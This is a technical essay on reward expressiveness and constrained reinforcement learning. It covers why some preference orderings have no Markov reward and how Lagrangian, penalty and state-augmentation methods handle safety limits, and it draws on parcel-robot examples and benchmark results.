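With the right memory, an agent can find the best policy under CVaR, but no reward over histories reproduces the whole CVaR ordering, because CVaR violates independence. Suppose a designer scores policies by the average of the worst half of their outcomes. A certain 1 scores 1, and a coin toss between 0 and 10 scores 0. If a second coin toss replaces each option with 20 half the time, the first option still scores 1. But the worst half of the second option's outcomes now contains 0 and 10 equally often, so it scores 5 and the preference reverses.

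Bowling and colleagues' example of risk aversion has the same difficulty. An agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1 for itself, and the designer penalises the variance of the total. If the penalty is large enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and propose enlarging the state. If the state includes the first payment, a reward can make the opposite choice optimal. But a variance penalty also violates independence, so even with the enlarged state, no reward reproduces the designer's full preference ordering.

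### When the requirement is about averages

The parcel robot's breakage limit also violates independence. The operator prefers any policy within the limit of 0.1 expected breakages to any policy that exceeds it, so always taking the slow route (value 6, no breakages) beats always taking the fast one (value 10, 0.2 breakages). Now suppose that, under either policy, a coin toss sends the robot along the slow route half the time. The slow policy still has a value of 6. The fast policy now has a value of 8 and 0.1 expected breakages, which is just within the limit, so the operator prefers it.

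Continuity fails too. The even mixture is better than the slow route, which is better than the fast route. By continuity, some blend of the even mixture and the fast route should be exactly as good as the slow route. But any blend that includes more of the fast route exceeds the limit and is worse than the slow route, while the even mixture itself is better. Bowling and colleagues make the same point about constrained MDPs with a small example of their own. (Their printed case against continuity labels one history infeasible when it isn't, but the conclusion is right.)

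Skalse and Abate's Theorem 1 covers a broad class of such requirements. The designer has several reward functions $R_1, \ldots, R_k$, with expected returns $J_1, \ldots, J_k$, and a rule that ranks policies by these returns. If any Markov reward reproduces the ranking, then a weighted sum does:

$$R(s,a) = w_1 R_1(s,a) + \cdots + w_k R_k(s,a).$$

The proof relies on expected return being linear in a policy's occupancy measure. Two policies with the same $J_1, \ldots, J_k$ must tie under the rule, so they must also have the same expected return $J$ under the single reward. Any change in occupancy that leaves every $J_i$ unchanged therefore leaves $J$ unchanged too, and by linearity $J$ must be a weighted sum of the $J_i$, plus a constant. The theorem resembles one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955, which derives a group's utility as a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

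Many natural rules for combining objectives are not weighted sums, such as maximising the lowest value that any objective receives. Suppose a robot serves two customers and can give either one a value of 4 and the other nothing. Both policies have a lowest value of 0. If the robot tosses a coin to choose between them, each customer gets 2 on average, so the mixture has a lowest value of 2. No Markov reward can rank a mixture above both of its parts, so none can reproduce this ordering.

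Strict priorities, such as safety first and speed only as a tie-breaker, satisfy independence but violate continuity, because even the smallest gain in safety outweighs any gain in speed. Skalse and Abate also prove that no Markov reward can express the goal of meeting as many targets as possible, or of maximising one return once another has reached a threshold, except in trivial cases, such as when every policy already meets the threshold.

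Their explanation of why these rules fail is less convincing. They suggest that an agent maximising its worst objective may need to know how much of each reward it has already collected. That would be true if the rule applied to the totals of each run, but their definition applies it to expected totals, which a memoryless policy can always match. The robot with two customers could choose between them at random each time and do just as well. For this kind of requirement, the obstacle is the shape of the objective, so more memory doesn't remove it.

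The repair is an algorithm that optimises the rule itself. Skalse and Abate sketch one for any rule that scores policies by a differentiable function $U(J_1, \ldots, J_k)$. If $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the policy, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta U = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\partial U}{\partial J_i}\, \nabla_\theta J_i.$$

Each training step is then an ordinary reinforcement-learning step on a weighted sum of the rewards, but the weights change with the policy. If the robot's current policy gives its two customers 3 and 1, the algorithm puts most of the weight on the second customer, then shifts weight back to the first as the gap closes. It uses a smoothed version of the minimum because the exact minimum has a kink where the two values are equal. This makes learning more complicated, because the algorithm has to estimate every $J_i$ and follow a reward that keeps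 changing.

*Convex MDPs*, which Zahavy and co-authors studied in 2021, extend the idea from a few expected returns to the whole occupancy measure. The agent minimises a convex function of its occupancy measure, and an ordinary MDP is the special case in which that function is linear. Santos and colleagues give two nonlinear examples, which are visiting all states as evenly as possible and matching a demonstrator's occupancy measure.

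These objectives also show why a designer has to specify whether a requirement applies to each run or only to the average over runs. Suppose a robot should explore two rooms evenly. If it tosses a coin before each run and stays in one room throughout, its expected occupancy is even, although no single run explores both rooms. A designer who wants each run to cover both has to score each run separately and then average the scores. That reward depends on the run's history, which the designer can handle by adding memory to the state.

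### What a comparison of 17 formalisms adds

Subramani and colleagues extend this distinction into a general classification of 17 ways of specifying objectives. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they determine whether the first can express every policy ordering that the second can. They call a rule *inner* if it applies to each run's totals before averaging, and *outer* if it applies to the averages.

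They prove that inner rules are exactly as expressive as arbitrary utilities over runs. Outer rules can express goals that no such utility can, such as making a certain run happen with a probability of at least 50%, with no credit for going higher. Any utility that favours the run would keep rewarding the agent for making it more likely. Strict priorities can be harder still to express, since some cannot be represented by giving each policy a single score, however the scores are chosen.

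Subramani and colleagues also find that the practical formalisms cannot be ranked from least to most expressive. In linear temporal logic, for example, the designer writes a formula that is true or false of a run, such as "the robot eventually leaves the room". A robot with a fixed chance of leaving at every step, however small, is certain to leave eventually, while a robot with no chance of leaving never will. Discounted rewards cannot reproduce this jump, even with a reward machine, because their expected returns change smoothly with the policy. But a Markov reward can easily give a strict ranking of three deterministic policies in an environment without chance, which temporal logic cannot do because a formula has only two values.

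The comparison shows what each formalism can express in principle, but little about how hard each is to use. To match every possible score on occupancy measures, an outer rule may need a separate reward function for each combination of state, action and next state, or 1,600 of them with 20 states and 4 actions. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive formalisms are too hard to optimise in general, and they leave the trade-off between expressiveness and difficulty to later work.

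Their definition also lets the designer write a new specification for each environment. The comparison therefore leaves out the difficulty posed by tasks that have a suitable Markov reward in every environment but need a different one in each.

### When the task is about what remains possible

The instruction "You should always be able to return to the start" requires a robot to stay able to return, even if it never does. Skalse and Abate call such requirements *modal tasks* and represent them with a reward $R^{\Diamond}(s,a,\tau)$ that depends on the transition function $\tau$ as well as the state and action. For example, the robot could receive 1 for reaching its goal and −1 for entering any state from which it can no longer return to the start.

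According to their Theorem 3, every modal reward has an equivalent ordinary reward in each environment, but no single ordinary reward is equivalent to it in all environments, unless the dependence on $\tau$ makes no real difference. Suppose the stairwell door opens from both sides in one building and locks behind the robot in another. The reward for entering the stairwell should be 0 in the first building and −1 in the second, but a Markov reward defined on the robot's position and action must be the same in both.

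The theorem is close to a restatement of the definitions. Once $\tau$ is fixed, $R^{\Diamond}$ is already an ordinary reward, and by Skalse and Abate's definition, dependence on $\tau$ makes no real difference exactly when one ordinary reward works in every environment. Their more important claim is that, in practice, building a new reward for each environment takes detailed knowledge that designers often lack.

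With a complete map, the repair is simple. A program can start from the charger and mark every state from which some action can lead there, then every state from which some action can lead to a marked one, and so on until there are no more to mark. The reward then penalises entering any unmarked state. Alternatively, if the robot can observe the type of lock on each door, the designer can add this information to the state so that one reward works in both buildings. Without a map or a view of the locks, the robot has to learn which changes it can undo, and it may discover that a door locks only by getting stuck behind it. Both repairs therefore depend on knowledge of the environment, and gathering that knowledge can cause the harm that the requirement is meant to prevent.

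Skalse and Abate give two reasons why modal requirements matter for safety. First, an agent trained in a simulator may face greater dangers in the real world, so a designer may want it to avoid both unsafe states and states from which it could *quickly* reach one. Second, a designer who wants to limit side effects but cannot list everything the agent might damage can ask it to avoid closing off options. For instance, Krakovna and co-authors proposed in 2018 to penalise an agent for making other states harder to reach. Skalse and Abate describe this work as a way to make agents more robust to a misspecified reward.

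A modal requirement can serve as a safeguard against misspecification, but it has to be well specified too. For example, delivering a parcel and breaking one are both hard to reverse, so a penalty on every irreversible change would discourage both. The designer still has to specify which options are worth keeping.

### How much does the limit matter?

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in *Reward is enough* (2021) that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. Vamplew and co-authors replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that a single reward is an inadequate basis for developing and aligning general AI, and that agents need several. Skalse and Abate describe the reply as relying on qualitative arguments and biological evidence. Their own work is narrower and more certain, since it proves which orderings a single reward can represent.

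The theorems do not refute Silver and co-authors, because an agent could develop every ability we associate with intelligence by maximising one reward, even if that reward fails to represent what its designer wanted. On alignment, the theorems give more support to Vamplew and co-authors, because they show that some reasonable intentions have no exact Markov reward. But an agent with several objectives can still learn from a single weighted reward at each moment, as long as the weights can change. And because the theorems are about exact representation, we can't tell from them how badly an agent will behave if its designer uses the nearest Markov reward.

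Skalse and Abate leave this last question open and suggest looking for a bound on the loss. A basic bound is easy to derive. Let $U(\pi)$ be the designer's true score for a policy, and suppose that some Markov reward has an expected return $J(\pi)$ that never differs from $U(\pi)$ by more than $\epsilon$. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy by the true score and $\hat{\pi}$ is the best by the Markov reward, then

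$$U(\pi^*) \le J(\pi^*) + \epsilon \le J(\hat{\pi}) + \epsilon \le U(\hat{\pi}) + 2\epsilon.$$

The designer loses at most $2\epsilon$, so the loss is small if the true objective is nearly linear over the policies the agent can follow. A concave utility is nearly linear when the stakes vary little.

For other goals, the bound is too weak to help. In the example with two customers, the worst value rises from 0 to 2 and falls back to 0 as the robot shifts from one customer to the other. The closest linear score is a constant 1, which is wrong by up to 1, so the bound allows a loss of 2. That loss can occur because a reward that values both customers equally makes all divisions of the robot's time equally good, so training may produce a robot that ignores one customer completely.

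Strict priorities are easier to handle with a single reward. Suppose that every deterministic policy short of the best safety score falls short by at least 0.01, and that no policy is more than 10 points faster than another. A weight above 1,000 on safety then ensures that the optimal policy respects the priority, although the ordering of other policies may still be wrong. The designer has to either know these gaps or choose a very large weight. If the weights are uncertain, an agent can prepare for all of them. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) studies how many simulator queries it takes to find near-optimal policies for every weighting at once. But this covers only weighted sums, which a single reward can already express.

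The need for memory is often less of a problem for large language models than in robotics, because the state can include the whole text so far. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) describes ways of combining several objectives into one training signal, including taking the lowest score. Applying such a rule to the scores of a single response gives an ordinary reward for that response. But a developer may instead want to raise the average score of the worst-served group of users, or to cap the average rate of harmful answers. These rules apply to averages, and no reward for individual responses can reproduce the ordering the developer intends.

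## Why safety requirements are often stated as constraints

The parcel robot's operator wants to limit average breakages, and no Markov reward fully reproduces that preference. Many researchers in safe reinforcement learning would advise the operator to state the limit as a constraint instead of including it in the reward. For example, Zhang, Vuong and Ross write in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) that unsafe behaviours are "best captured through constraints".

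Researchers give three reasons for stating safety requirements as constraints, and often don't distinguish between them. The *expressive* argument is that a constraint can require behaviour that no single reward picks out. The *specification* argument is that people find it easier to set a limit on harm than to say how much harm a gain in performance would justify. The *engineering* argument is that a team can measure and audit safety more easily when its signal is separate from the reward. Only the expressive argument depends on the limits of Markov rewards. The other two would hold even if every task had a perfect reward.

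### The constrained MDP

The standard framework is the constrained MDP, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. It adds cost functions $C_1, \ldots, C_m$ to an ordinary MDP, each with a limit $d_i$. A cost function assigns a number to each step, just as a reward function does, and a policy's expected cost is

$$J_{C_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t C_i(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

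The agent's problem is then

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i \ \text{ for } i = 1, \ldots, m.$$

A policy that stays within every limit is *feasible*.

Expected costs are linear in the occupancy measure, just as expected return is. Szepesvári explains in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* what follows from this. If the environment is small and known, a linear program finds the best occupancy measure, and the policy can be read off from it. The agent doesn't need memory, but it may need to choose at random, which is never necessary in an ordinary MDP. (With $m$ constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most $m$ states.)

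The best policy can also depend on where runs start, because the limit applies to the average over all runs. Suppose half the robot's runs start in a building that has only the slow route. The robot can then take the fast route on every run in the other building and still break only 0.1 parcels per run on average, but only that building's customers get broken parcels.

Other constraints are stricter about individual runs. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) mentions limits on the probability that a run's total cost passes some level, and limits on the average cost of the worst runs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds costs that apply to a whole run and cannot be written as a sum over its steps.

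### Why no fixed penalty solves the two-route problem

The parcel robot can take the fast route (value 10, 0.2 expected breakages) with probability $p$ and otherwise the slow one (value 6, no breakages). This policy has an expected value of $6 + 4p$ and $0.2p$ expected breakages, so the limit of 0.1 allows any $p$ up to 0.5. Since value rises with $p$, the best policy is to choose the route by tossing a fair coin, which gives an expected value of 8 and 0.1 expected breakages.

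Now suppose the operator drops the limit and subtracts a penalty of $\lambda$ for each broken parcel. The robot then maximises

$$6 + 4p - 0.2\lambda p = 6 + (4 - 0.2\lambda)\,p.$$

If $\lambda$ is below 20, the robot always takes the fast route and breaks twice as many parcels as the operator allows. If $\lambda$ is above 20, it always takes the slow route and gets 2 points less value than it could within the limit. At exactly 20, every choice of $p$ scores 6, so the robot has no reason to prefer the coin toss to either route. A more elaborate Markov reward doesn't help, because the coin toss always scores halfway between the two routes.

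The number 20 is the optimal Lagrange multiplier for this problem. The *Lagrangian* combines the value and the constraint in one expression:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

Paternain and co-authors proved in 2019 that constrained MDPs have no *duality gap*. This means that the maximum of $L$ over policies, at the $\lambda \ge 0$ that makes this maximum smallest, equals the best value any feasible policy can achieve. In the example, $L = 6 + 4p - \lambda(0.2p - 0.1)$, which equals 8 for every $p$ when $\lambda = 20$. So the multiplier gives the value of the best feasible policy but doesn't identify that policy for the robot.

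A designer who knows the optimal multiplier still can't reliably get the right policy by inserting it into one reward and solving an ordinary MDP. Szepesvári calls the belief that this works the scalarization fallacy. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so a solver may return one, and in the example both deterministic policies are wrong. He adds that the designer needs a policy whose score would not fall even if someone chose $\lambda$ again after seeing the policy. Only the coin toss meets this requirement, because at $p = 0.5$ the term that contains $\lambda$ vanishes. If the robot always takes the fast route, raising $\lambda$ lowers the score without limit, and if it always takes the slow route, setting $\lambda$ to zero lowers the score from 8 to 6.

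The expressive argument is therefore correct, but how much it matters depends on which other policies are available. A middle route with a value of 8.1 and 0.1 expected breakages would beat the coin toss, and any penalty between 19 and 21 per breakage would make it the unique optimum. If its value were 7.9 instead, no penalty on breakages would make it optimal. An operator might still prefer it to the coin toss, since Szepesvári points out that random behaviour raises problems of accountability and is hard to explain to customers. But restricting the search to deterministic policies makes the problem computationally hard, as even checking whether a feasible one exists is NP-hard.

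Constraints can also express some sets of acceptable policies that no single reward can. In the alternating version of the XOR task, the agent should use action $a_1$ in exactly one of two states. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities that it takes $a_1$ in each state, and scale the costs so that the expected total cost is $x + y$. Requiring this total to be at most 1 and at least 1 allows both good deterministic policies and excludes both bad ones. It also allows a policy that tosses a coin in each state, because that policy has the same occupancy measure as an even mixture of the good ones. The designer would need to add memory to exclude it.

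### Adjusting the penalty during training

*Lagrangian methods* change the penalty as the agent learns. After each round of training, the algorithm compares the policy's expected cost with the limit and updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. The penalty rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it is within it, so the designer no longer has to guess the weight.

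For the parcel robot, take $\alpha = 30$ and start with no penalty. The robot takes the fast route and exceeds the limit by 0.1, so each update adds 3 to $\lambda$. After seven updates $\lambda$ is 21, and the robot switches to the slow route. It is now 0.1 below the limit, so the next update lowers $\lambda$ to 18 and the robot switches back. It keeps alternating, and over many rounds its average value is 8 and its average breakages are 0.1. But the robot doesn't choose its route by the coin toss in any round, so if training stops, the operator gets a robot that always takes one route.

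Szepesvári traces this problem to the relative speed of the two updates. In the example, the robot finds its best response to each new penalty before the penalty changes again. He proposes changing the policy gradually and adjusting the multiplier much faster. If the robot's $p$ is a little above 0.5, the multiplier then quickly grows past 20 and pushes $p$ down. If $p$ is a little below 0.5, the multiplier quickly shrinks and $p$ drifts up again. As a result, $p$ settles at 0.5. This requires a learning method that changes the policy in small steps, as gradient methods do, rather than jumping straight to the optimum for the current penalty.

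He tests the idea on a problem with one state and two actions, where the agent should take a costly action exactly half the time. The policy converges with the fast multiplier, although slowly and with oscillations, while only the multiplier converges with the fast policy. Nearly all the papers he knows of that separate the two speeds use the slow multiplier, including *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), which adds the constraint to the reward as a penalty. But there is little evidence for his fast-multiplier version. The Lagrangian doesn't satisfy the conditions of the theorem that motivates it, and he lists proving that the method works as an open problem.

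Large multipliers can also disrupt learning. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) gave a simulated agent the impossible requirement of never touching the ground, then replaced it with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. The multiplier kept growing while the agent could not comply, and eventually the agent's performance collapsed. They fixed this by rescaling the weights on the reward and the constraints so that the weights always add up to 1.

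The Lagrangian methods described so far aim to satisfy the constraint by the end of training, which is too late if the agent trains on a real robot among real people. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead compute a new multiplier at every update, choosing it so that the next policy should stay within the limit. They also restrict how far the policy can move in one update, and prove that its expected cost satisfies

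$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the permitted move and $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose a single action. The guarantee holds throughout training, but it is loose when the discount factor is close to 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, dividing by $(1-\gamma)^2$ multiplies the permitted excess by 10,000.

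### Keeping the multiplier after training

If the trained policy depends on a multiplier that never settles, one option is to keep updating the multiplier while the agent acts. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) develops this approach. In its example, an agent watches two regions from a hub between them. From the hub it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the hub. It should spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the hub.

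Under a fixed weighting, the agent earns 1 for each step at the hub and $\lambda_1$ or $\lambda_2$ for each step in a region. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the hub, which leaves too little time for the two regions. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region forever. If both weights equal 1, every policy is optimal, including the right one.

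Their method adds the multipliers to the state. In training, the agent learns what to do in each state for every setting of the multipliers, which is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. After training, the policy is fixed but the multipliers keep changing. When the agent neglects a region, that region's multiplier grows until the agent moves there. The multipliers therefore serve as memory, recording how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement.

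With memory, the agent can solve the task without acting randomly. It could repeat a six-step patrol (hub, first region, first region, hub, second region, second region) and spend exactly a third of its time in each place. If the state recorded which step of the patrol the agent was on, a Markov reward could make the patrol uniquely optimal, but the designer would have to find the patrol first. With multipliers in the state, the designer only has to specify the required shares of time.

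Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the agent meets every requirement in the long run with probability 1, and that its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount that shrinks with the step size. The proof assumes that training has found an optimal policy for every setting of the multipliers and that some policy more than meets every requirement. They also tested the method on a simulated agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. The agent met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

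A long-run guarantee is weaker than it may sound. If the parcel robot updates its multiplier after every run, a broken parcel raises $\lambda$ by $0.9\alpha$ and a run without breakages lowers it by $0.1\alpha$. After a breakage, the robot may therefore need up to nine careful runs before it takes the fast route again. But after many fast runs without a breakage, $\lambda$ may be so low that the robot can break several parcels before it slows down. Because $\lambda$ cannot fall below zero, there is a limit to how many breakages those earlier runs can offset. This is probably acceptable for parcels, but few people would accept a robot that is allowed to injure someone because it has been careful for a month.

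### When a large penalty is enough

If the operator allows no breakages at all, the simplest reply to the expressive argument is a very large penalty. In the two-route example, any penalty above 20 makes the robot always take the slow route, which is also the constrained optimum when the limit is zero.

This works whenever costs are never negative, at least one policy has an expected cost of zero, and there are finitely many states and actions. As with the large weight for strict priorities, the penalty only has to exceed the most value that any policy can gain over the best safe one, divided by the smallest expected cost of any deterministic policy that isn't completely safe. Safe policies incur no penalty, so the reward still ranks them by value. A zero limit never requires random choices, because it amounts to forbidding certain actions in certain states, which leaves an ordinary MDP.

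Szepesvári describes the corresponding constraint for forbidden states, which charges a cost for entering them and allows a total of zero. (He also sets the discount factor for this cost to zero, but then the constraint would only apply to the first step. Any positive discount factor works.)

The required penalty can be very large. If the fast route breaks a parcel in one run in 10,000, the penalty has to exceed $4/0.0001 = 40{,}000$. Discounting raises the required penalty further, because at $\gamma = 0.9$ a breakage 50 steps away counts for about 0.5% of one now. If every way of delivering a parcel carries some risk, a large enough penalty makes the robot stay on its charger. A limit of zero has the same effect, but the operator can raise the limit enough to permit some deliveries. A higher limit brings back the problem with fixed penalties.

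Even when the best behavior under a penalty is the intended behavior, the agent may not learn it. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned rewards for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. With a fixed penalty of 1, it spent far too much time outside the safe area. With a penalty of 5, it stayed inside but never learned to earn any reward. This is one task with a few settings, and it may have allowed some time outside the area, but the difficulty is general. An agent penalized heavily early on may stop exploring before it discovers how to do the task safely.

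The large-penalty approach also works for some limits above zero, if they apply to each run rather than to an average. For "at most one broken parcel per run", the designer can add the number of parcels broken so far to the state and penalise the robot heavily when it breaks a second one. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a 2022 version by Sootla and co-authors, in which the reward becomes minus infinity once the agent has used up its allowance. The 2026 paper uses a bounded penalty instead, because its performance guarantees require it.

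An agent may need both memory and penalties. In a grid-world experiment in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), the agent performed well and satisfied the constraint only when it had both. In a simulated highway task, the agent learned a safe policy with memory alone, but it was overcautious without the penalty.

### Stating a limit or setting a price

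Even if a suitable penalty exists, the designer still has to find it. Ray and colleagues object that there is no way to tell before training which penalty will produce the required level of safety. In the example with the middle route worth 8.1, the penalty has to be between 19 and 21, and calculating that range requires knowing the value and breakages of every route. The right penalty also changes with the environment. If the fast route is worth 14 in another building, the break-even penalty in the two-route problem rises from 20 to 40, while a limit of 0.1 breakages doesn't need to change.

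Roy and colleagues, who worked on characters for video games, measured how hard this search was. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden ground 99% of the time, and keeping its energy from running out 99% of the time. They tried seven values for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With only the marker requirement, agents trained with any of the seven penalties satisfied it, and many also navigated well. With two requirements, 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that did both, and with all three, none of the 343 did.

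They conclude that tuning penalties by hand doesn't scale. The result supports this, although seven values is a coarse grid, and a run could fail because of poor training rather than a bad penalty. Constraints still needed some tuning. When they imposed five constraints at once with a Lagrangian method, the agent obeyed them but didn't do its task. It did both after they added another constraint requiring it to reach its goal in 99% of episodes.

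Roy and colleagues set each cost to 1 when a specified behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, so dividing the expected discounted cost by the sum of the discount weights gives a frequency between 0 and 1. This lets the designer write a limit such as "at most 1% of steps" directly. When costs are on an arbitrary scale, a limit can be as hard to interpret as a penalty. Roy and colleagues note that Zhang and colleagues first had to train an agent without constraints to find a sensible range of limits. Choosing a frequency still takes some thought, since a limit of 1% of steps allows two bad steps in a 200-step delivery.

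Roy and colleagues think it matters little whether the reward hypothesis is true, because a correct reward may exist and still be too complicated for a person to write. This is a stronger practical reason to use constraints than the argument that Markov rewards can't express some tasks, because it also applies to the many tasks they can express.

But a limit doesn't always match what the designer wants. Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost further doesn't make the system meaningfully safer. That is plausible for a motor's temperature but much less so for broken parcels, since the tenth does as much harm as the first. A constrained agent is indifferent between breaking no parcels and breaking 0.1 per run if both policies earn the same value. An operator who cares about every parcel could combine the limit with a modest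 penalty.

If the operator knows the price of a breakage, a penalty is better than a limit. Suppose the operator pays 5 in compensation for each broken parcel, in the same units as delivery value, and has no other reason to avoid breakages. The fast route is then worth $10 - 0.2 \times 5 = 9$, which beats the slow route's 6, and a limit of 0.1 would waste value. The multiplier can help the operator spot this mistake. With a limit of $d$, the robot's best value is $6 + 20d$ for any $d$ up to 0.2, so the multiplier is 20. The operator is therefore giving up 20 points of value for each parcel saved, four times the compensation.

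### Measuring safety separately

Ray and colleagues give the fullest engineering argument. They built Safety Gym, simulated environments in which robots do simple tasks among hazards such as fragile vases and moving obstacles. At each step, the software reports the task reward, a cost for each kind of hazard that carries a constraint, and an overall cost. An engineer can therefore tell whether a robot that earns less reward has become worse at its task or just more careful, and which hazards it still runs into. They also recommend reporting the average cost over all of training, since a safe final policy doesn't undo the damage done while the agent was learning.

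These are good reasons to record costs separately, but not necessarily to use constraints. The operator of the parcel robot can log every breakage and still train the robot with a penalty. A constraint can also lose the detail that separate signals provide. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues combine all the hazards into one cost with one limit, so the agent can trade one kind of accident for another without exceeding the limit.

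They also conjecture that costs will transfer between tasks better than rewards do. A cost for hitting a person is relevant whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product may be useless for another. A designer could reuse the cost as a penalty, but would have to find a new weight for each task. The advantage of a constraint is again that its limit can stay the same.

Critics reply that constraints only move the alignment problem from the reward to the cost functions, because someone still has to write those functions and a mistake in them can be as dangerous as a mistake in the reward. Ray and colleagues answer that an algorithm can learn costs from human feedback just as it can learn rewards, and that dividing instructions into things to do and things to avoid should make them easier to learn. The division gives the learner useful structure, but a learned cost can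 be wrong in the same ways as a learned reward, and an agent that stays within a limit on the wrong cost is not safe.

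## How well constraints work, and what they leave unsolved

A limit on expected breakages can fail to distinguish frequent small losses from rare large ones. Suppose one robot carries parcels one at a time and breaks one parcel in every ten runs. Another carries a hundred at a time on a trolley, which tips over in one run in a thousand and breaks them all. Both break 0.1 parcels per run on average, so a limit on the expected total allows either both robots or neither. An operator worried about losing a hundred parcels at once needs a different kind of limit.

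### What each kind of limit permits

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven common formulations. Besides the expected total, a designer can limit how often a run goes badly, what may happen in any run, or what may happen at any step. A *chance constraint* caps the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a level $d$:

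$$P\left(\sum_t C(s_t,a_t) > d\right) \le \delta.$$

An *almost-sure constraint* requires the total to stay within $d$ with probability 1. A per-step constraint applies to each moment separately, like a speed limit.

Which robot counts as safer can depend on which of these limits the operator sets. If breakages are allowed in at most 1% of runs, the trolley robot complies and the robot that carries single parcels doesn't. If at most one breakage is allowed in any run, only the single-parcel robot complies. But a robot could meet this second limit and still break a parcel on every run, so an operator who cares about both routine damage and disasters needs both limits.

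The differences disappear if no violation is acceptable. Since costs are never negative, an expected total of zero means that each run's total is zero with probability one. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that the limit should be zero wherever a violation would be catastrophic, as with robots working near people. They think positive limits suit gradual costs such as wear or battery use.

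An expected limit can also enforce a chance constraint indirectly. Each run with any breakage adds at least one to the count, so the probability of a breakage is at most the expected number of breakages. A limit of 0.1 therefore guarantees that at most 10% of runs include one. This can be much stricter than necessary. The trolley robot, for example, reaches the limit even though it breaks something in only 0.1% of runs.

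Designers often accept these drawbacks because linear programming can handle expected totals. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, notes that finding the best policy is NP-hard under the other kinds of limit on a run's total. McMahan's algorithm avoids this difficulty by tolerating a small excess over each limit. It adds the remaining budget to the state and lets the agent decide how much to allow after each possible outcome. With a fixed number of limits, the algorithm runs in polynomial time and either finds a policy at least as good as the best fully compliant one or reports that no policy complies.

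### What the benchmarks found

In 2019, Ray and colleagues tested limits on the expected number of unsafe steps in Safety Gym. Their 18 environments combined three robots (a point robot, a car and a four-legged walker), three tasks (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box) and two densities of hazards. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and each step with an unsafe interaction counted as 1 toward the limit. They trained two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, on the reward alone. They also trained Lagrangian versions of both, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode on average.

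Across all environments, PPO's Lagrangian version earned 24% of plain PPO's return and had 2.6% of its excess cost (the cost above the limit). For TRPO's Lagrangian version, the figures were 33% and 1.8%. CPO earned 78% of plain PPO's return but had 59% of its excess cost. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's excess cost to approximation errors in the algorithm.

An agent can earn a low return because it gives up reward to stay safe or because it learns poorly. For the four-legged robot, poor learning seems more likely. It learned to walk well when trained on the reward alone, but with either Lagrangian method it earned at most 5% of plain PPO's return. A robot allowed 25 unsafe steps could probably do better. Ray and colleagues also ran each experiment only three times and did not test a fixed penalty. Their results therefore show that Lagrangian methods can keep the average number of unsafe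 steps close to a limit, but not that they work better than a penalty.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *CRAX*, using a newer benchmark with eight tasks, each at three difficulty levels. They usually trained each method ten times for 500 million steps, again with a limit of 25. The table shows how many of the eight tasks each method completed within the limit at each level. The last column shows how many of the 24 combinations of task and level each method led, with the highest reward of any method that stayed within the limit.

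| Method | Safe at level 1 | Safe at level 2 | Safe at level 3 | Highest safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, reward only | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| PPO, costs subtracted from reward | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| P3O | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

(FOCOPS is the method that Zhang, Vuong and Ross proposed in 2020. P3O raises a penalty while the agent exceeds the limit.)

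Subtracting the cost from the reward worked as well as the Lagrangian method on the easiest tasks but was much less safe on the harder ones, as expected, since the penalty doesn't include the limit. PPO-Lagrangian had the best safety record but seldom the highest reward. Rankings by reward also depend heavily on ordinary tuning. On one task, reducing how far the policy could change per update raised the rewards of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS.

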